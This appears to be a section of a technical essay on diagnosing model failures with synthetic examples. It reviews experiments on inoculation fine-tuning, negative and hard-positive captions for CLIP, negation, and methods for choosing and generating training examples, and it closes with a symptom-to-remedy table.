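When the objective favours the right behaviour, the next step is a short experiment that Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. They took models that did well on an ordinary test but badly on a set of difficult cases, trained them further on up to 1,000 of those cases, and repeated both tests.

Most of their models predicted whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The difficult cases came from simple edits, such as adding the words "and false is not true" to the second sentence, which doesn't change the answer. The last row of the table covers a different task, finding the answer to a question in a passage.

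| Difficult cases | Gap after the small dose | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|
| "And true is true" added to the second sentence | Over 90% closed with 100 examples | Held up |
| "And false is not true" added to the second sentence | Over 90% closed with 100 examples | Held up |
| Spelling errors | Barely changed | Held up |
| Padding added to the first sentence | Barely changed | Held up |
| Reasoning about quantities | Closed with 100 examples | Fell |
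| Misleading sentence added to the passage | About 60% closed with 400 examples | Fell |

If the gap closes and ordinary performance holds, the original data probably lacked such cases. A hundred examples were less than 0.03% of the original training set, too few to teach a model much new. But the model may have learned only to ignore the phrase "and false is not true", without learning anything about negation, and that would be enough to pass a test that uses the same phrase.

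Training on a small number of new examples can also hide a wrong objective for a while, because those examples have correct labels. Liu and colleagues were separating weaknesses in the data from weaknesses in the model, and they assumed that the ordinary test's labels were correct. A developer can check for a hidden wrong objective by resuming the original training afterwards and seeing whether the failure returns.

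If adding examples changes nothing, Liu and colleagues suspect a weakness in the model itself. They gave one model the ability to read individual letters, and it still could not adapt to misspellings. But there may also be too few added examples, or the input may lack the necessary information, as when a robot's camera can't see the gripper. The original gap may also have been too small for a fix to show much. Padding, for example, had lowered one model's score by only 2.5 points. It makes sense to try more examples before a larger model, and to check that a person can answer correctly from the same input.

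A fall in ordinary performance means that the new cases somehow conflict with the old ones. In the quantity questions, the conflict came from how the set was built. Liu and colleagues found that three crude rules answer 82% of the set correctly. One rule answers "neither" whenever the second sentence contains "more than" or "less than", which is right 95% of the time in this set but unreliable elsewhere. In the reading task, the misleading sentence always came last, so a model could do well by ignoring the end of every passage.

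A set in which every example has the same label has a similar effect, since the model can learn to give that label to everything. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) also reports that a model did worse on ordinary tests after training on a few hundred altered examples of reasoning about tables. Before concluding that a model can't learn both kinds of case, a developer should check how many of the new ones a few simple rules can label correctly. If the rules fail, the model may lack capacity, like the straight line fitted to a curve, or the new examples may have changed the proportion of failures in the training data.

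### Test failures that the training left out

If training on a few synthetic negatives helps, it is reasonable to train on more of them and to use harder tests. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained versions of CLIP on three kinds of wrong caption, made by replacing a word, swapping two words, or inserting "no" or "not". They tested each version on all three kinds, and then on a new set of wrong captions written by ChatGPT. In every test the model chooses between two captions, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

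| Wrong captions used in training | Replaced words, by rule | Swapped words, by rule | Inserted "not", by rule | Replaced words, by ChatGPT | Swapped words, by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 68.8% | 61.2% | 84.8% | 70.8% |
| Replaced words | 94.5% | 90.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% | 74.9% |
| Swapped words | 82.9% | 94.5% | 77.6% | 85.5% | 76.2% |
| Inserted "not" | 77.2% | 68.9% | 99.5% | 85.0% | 70.3% |

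The bottom row shows why a developer should keep some failure types out of training. The model in that row is nearly perfect on the type it trained on but has improved almost not at all on any other. It could achieve this by giving a lower score to any caption that contains "no" or "not", which would make it worse at understanding true captions that contain "not".

Testing on negatives from a different generator exposes a different weakness. Training on captions with swapped words raised accuracy on rule-made swaps by 26 points, but on ChatGPT's swaps by only 5. The ChatGPT test was not too hard, since the model trained without wrong captions did slightly better on it than on the rule-made test. That model also had room to improve, since people scored 99.5%.

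The rules produced captions such as "olives and grapes inside a plate", which a reader can reject without seeing the picture. Hsieh and colleagues ran two text-only programs on ten existing caption tests. One program scores how plausible a sentence is, and the other checks its grammar. On nine of the ten tests, at least one of them beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP. An easy way to check any set of invented failures is to hide the part of the input that the learner is supposed to need and see whether a model can still find the failures.

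Hsieh and colleagues removed these traces by asking ChatGPT for fluent, sensible captions and then selecting examples until neither program did better than guessing. People also discarded captions that happened to be true, such as one that changed "child" to "girl" for a picture of a girl.

The next test uses failures that nobody constructed. For CLIP, these would be real users' searches that returned the wrong pictures, though researchers have mostly relied on constructed captions. The sample has to be large enough to support the claim. If a repaired model handles 100 randomly chosen natural failures without a mistake, its true error rate on such cases could still be as high as about 3%. It would have to handle 300 without a mistake to lower that limit to about 1%.

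### Test acceptable cases that look like failures

All the tests so far would miss a model that had become too strict and rejected harmless rewordings. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) checks for this by adding such a rewording to each test. For a picture of brown grass, a model passes only if it scores both "brown grass" and "chestnut grass" higher than "blue grass".

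The table gives the results for replaced words. DAC-LLM is an earlier version of CLIP, trained on wrong captions and on varied descriptions of each image.

| Model | Original caption beats the wrong one | Original and rewording both beat it |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 48.9% |
| Kamath and colleagues' model, wrong captions only | 73.9% | 55.7% |
| The same, plus harmless rewordings | 69.0% | 58.0% |
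| People | 97% | 97% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33.3% |

Every model was bound to do worse on the stricter test, so the comparison with CLIP matters most. DAC-LLM's lead over CLIP shrank from 26 points to 2. On average, it scored the harmless rewordings slightly lower than the wrong captions. It had also lowered the scores of the original captions, which would matter to anyone who uses the scores to filter a dataset. The problem was much milder for swapped words, where the models trained on wrong captions lost 12.5 points on average and CLIP lost 10.9.

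Kamath and colleagues attribute this over-correction to the same shortcut that planted bugs can teach. Every edited caption in training was wrong, so a model could succeed just by detecting edits. The problem was a gap in the training data, which lacked edited captions that were still true, rather than the objective.

They therefore had a language model write one harmless rewording of each of 591,753 captions and trained on these together with the wrong captions. The last two rows of models in the table show a real but modest gain of 2.3 points on the stricter test and a loss of 4.9 points on the easier one, so a developer who looked only at the easier test would have rejected the better model.

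The rewordings have to stay close to the original. Adding loose paraphrases to another model's training left its result on replaced words almost unchanged, at 45.0%, and cut its result on swapped words from 61.6% to 45.4%. Each type of invented failure also needs its own acceptable counterparts, because training on harmless swaps did not make a model tolerant of harmless replacements, or the reverse. Excessive strictness, however, sometimes spread from one type to the other.

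### Teaching CLIP about absent objects

Negation shows why the whole series of tests is worth running. When asked for a picture with no dog, CLIP will probably return a picture of a dog. Captions rarely mention what is absent. As the researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi explains in Zewe's *Study shows vision-language models can’t handle queries with negation words*, no one captioning a picture of a dog jumping over a fence adds that there are no helicopters. *Not Just What's There* (2026) puts the share of training captions with any negation at 0.7% or less.

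In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) tested how well models handle negation, using multiple-choice questions with four captions per picture. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption named something in the picture and 3% of the time when it named something as absent. Versions with up to seven times as many parameters did no better, which is evidence against a simple lack of capacity as the cause.

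The team then had a language model name objects that would fit in each of about 10 million pictures, and used an object detector to confirm that they were missing. The team used these objects to write about 30 million true captions that mention something absent from the picture. For a second set, it wrote 40 million captions in groups of four, with one true and three false captions in each group. The table shows how further training affected CLIP. The search columns give the share of queries for which the right picture was among the first five results.

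| Further training | Ordinary search | Search with negation | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Ordinary captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| True captions that mention absent objects | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| The same, plus false captions | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

Alhamoud and colleagues report a gain of about 10 points on searches that include negation. But 6.5 of those points come from further training on ordinary captions, which leaves 3.3 for the captions with negation. On multiple-choice questions, the captions with negation helped more than the headline gain suggests, because further training on ordinary captions had made CLIP worse. A developer should always train a second copy of the model for as long on ordinary data, or the benefit of extra training will look like a benefit of the synthetic examples.

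The false captions added 7 more points in multiple choice but lost some of the gains in search. This resembles the third of Liu's outcomes, though the conflict can be avoided. NegCLIP, given the same training, rose from 28.6% to 56.2% in multiple choice and lost nothing in ordinary search. The study lacks a test from another generator. The language model Llama 3.1 helped word both the training captions and the test, and the false captions had the same four-way format as the questions.

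An earlier attempt, ConCLIP, shows how narrow a fix can be. It was trained on negated captions built from a single template. Alhamoud and colleagues found that it separated negated captions from plain ones but gave almost the same vector to every negated caption, whichever object was missing.

### Can a single similarity score be enough?

Even the best of these results, 56%, is poor for a question with four options. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that no further training can fix this, because one cosine between two vectors can't represent basic content together with negation, spatial relations or the pairing of objects with their properties. If they are right, the problem is a lack of capacity, and no set of captions will solve it.

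They argue that a picture's vector can't record which colour belongs to which object. The vector for a picture of a car and a ball has to be close to "car" and "ball" and far from everything else, so it belongs halfway between the two. Making the car red and the ball black moves the vector slightly towards "red" and "black", which gives car + ball + red + black, suitably scaled. A black car with a red ball has the same sum and therefore the same vector.

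The halfway point is the best position by the measure Kang and colleagues choose, but their stated requirement is only that the picture match "car" better than it matches objects that aren't in it. One could move the two pictures slightly apart, each with its caption, and still meet this requirement. Kang and colleagues allow for random shifts of this kind but not for systematic ones, which training might produce.

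For negation, they argue that "not a cat" must point exactly opposite to "cat". Two negated captions would then be only as similar as the two plain ones, when they should be more similar, since most things are neither a cat nor a dog. But all three of the paper's conditions on negation can be met if negated captions share a direction of their own. Let "cat", "dog" and the shared direction be at right angles to one another, and let "not a cat" be 0.6 of the shared direction minus 0.8 of "cat", with "not a dog" built the same way. Then "not a cat" has a similarity of −0.8 to "cat" and 0 to "dog", and the two negated captions have a similarity of 0.36, compared with 0 for "cat" and "dog". Alhamoud and colleagues found that an existing text-only model arranges captions in roughly this way, with one axis for the object and another for negation.

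The proof therefore seems to rule out less than Kang and colleagues claim. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) also disputes that CLIP's vectors have lost the pairing, and attributes the problem to the comparison between images and text. Its fix is also narrow. After training on pairings alone, the repaired model scored 31% on a test of spatial relations, the same as CLIP.

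A richer score does help, though. Kang and colleagues kept the similarity between every word and every patch of the image, and trained a small network on about 20,000 examples to compute a score from the resulting grid. Accuracy rose from 30.5% to 63.7% on a test of spatial relations with four options. On Alhamoud's multiple-choice questions it rose only from 41.5% to 48.6%, which is less than a model using a single score achieved after training on tens of millions of captions. This suggests that more training data could still help with negation. For spatial relations, the design of the score may well be the main obstacle, but a fair test would train both kinds of score on the same examples.

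### How many examples, and which ones?

Ba and colleagues' linear theory also gives a formula for the best amount of synthetic data. It treats the model one direction at a time, a direction being roughly one thing the model has to learn. Let *m* be the amount of synthetic information as a multiple of what the real data supply. The best value is

*m* = (*s* − *t*) / (2*e* − *s* − *t*),

where *s* is the random noise in the real labels, *t* the extra noise in the synthetic ones, and *e* the size of their systematic error. Take *s* = 1 and *t* = 0.2. If *e* is 1, the best amount of synthetic information equals the real amount. If *e* is 2.6, it drops to a fifth of that. If *e* is 0.5, the denominator is negative and more is always better. When the synthetic labels are both noisy and badly biased, the best amount is none.

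Few developers will know these quantities, so Ba and colleagues turn the idea into a selection method, Training-Aware Target Coverage (October 2026). It needs a small probe set of real, labelled cases. For each synthetic example, the method estimates how much one training step on it would reduce the error on the probe set, and ranks the examples by that estimate. It then builds the training set one example at a time. At each step, it picks from the best-ranked candidates the one whose input most fills the gaps that the chosen examples leave in covering the probe set.

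They tested this on 4,096 synthetic solutions to mathematics problems, about a third of which were not verified as correct. A model trained on the 128 solutions that the method picked scored 87.3% on a school arithmetic test, compared with 85.2% for choosing by coverage alone and 86.1% for the best rival method. The test had 1,024 questions, so the method's lead over coverage alone was about 22 questions. With 512 solutions, the rival matched the method.

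The method has not been tried on synthetic failures, where its results would depend heavily on the probe set. If the probe set contained only successes, nothing would lead the method to select a failure. A probe set of a few hundred real failures, with some acceptable cases that resemble them, would work much better.

Ranking can only select from existing examples. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026) describes Forge, a September 2026 method for deciding which new examples to make. Forge groups a system's failures by cause. For example, an agent followed too few musicians on one app and accepted too few payment requests on another, both times because it read only the first page of results. For each cause, a language model writes four kinds of new example, and a second model with access to search and other tools checks them.

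One recorded failure was a question about an actor to which the system replied "Michael J. Fox", while the answer key had "Michael Andrew Fox". Forge produced these variations:

- A question about another actor that also asks for the full name, so the correction still applies.
- A question that asks for Whoopi Goldberg's professional name, where giving the full name would be wrong.
- The original question with one change: it now asks for the name Fox uses professionally.
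- A question about the musician Prince's full name, with articles about other people called Prince added as a distraction.

The second and third do for this fix what "chestnut grass" does for CLIP. Without them, a learner could conclude that the full name is always right. (The original "failure" is itself doubtful, since most people would accept "Michael J. Fox". Checking for false negative labels should come before building four more examples on one.)

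Yuan and Qian mainly used the examples to improve a system's written instructions rather than to train its weights. Searching for better instructions on the original data gave an average score of 64.2 across eight tests. Adding synthetic examples based on randomly chosen cases lowered the average to 62.4. Basing them on the recorded failures instead raised it to 68.2, and using the four variations brought it to 72.2. They did not test the variations separately, so it is unclear how much of the last gain came from the close cases where the fix should not apply. When they trained a model's weights by reinforcement learning, adding Forge's examples improved results on three tests by 4 to 8 points, but they did not compare this with adding the same number of random examples.

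With either method, one still has to try several amounts. Kamath and colleagues varied the weight on wrong captions while keeping the weight on harmless rewordings fixed. The model passed the stricter test on replaced words 49.8% of the time with no wrong captions, 55.5% with a quarter of the full weight, and 58.0% with the full weight. Most of the benefit came from the first small amount, as it did in Liu's experiments, so a sensible plan is to start with a hundred or so examples, increase the number severalfold at each step, and stop when results on natural failures no longer improve or results on acceptable cases start to get worse.

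### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure scores as high as the right behaviour, or higher | Wrong objective | Score matched pairs with the reward, loss or grader used in training | Change the reward, grading or labels before adding examples |
| The right behaviour scores higher, but the learner still fails in rare situations | Coverage gap | Train on about 100 failure cases and check that ordinary performance holds | Add varied failures, with the right response where possible |
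| A small dose of failure cases changes nothing | Too few examples, missing information in the input, or too little capacity | Try a larger dose, then a larger model; see whether a person can judge from the same input | Add examples, improve the input or change the model's design |
| Ordinary performance falls | Crude patterns in the new cases, a changed share of failures, or too little capacity | Try simple rules on the new cases; compare the proportions of each label | Rewrite or reweight the examples; use a more flexible model if that fails |
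| The trained failure disappears and related ones remain | A gap filled too narrowly | Use held-out failure types and a different generator | Vary the situations, wording and causes |
| Invented failures are easy to catch and natural ones are not | Traces of construction, or the wrong mix of errors | Hide the input that the learner should need; collect natural failures | Remove the traces and train on some natural failures |
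| The learner rejects acceptable cases | Over-correction, or false negative labels | Test harmless variations of each failure type; check a sample of labels by hand | Add acceptable near copies and correct the labels |
| The failure returns when the original training resumes | An objective that still rewards it | Track the failure rate during further training | Change the objective, then repeat the tests |
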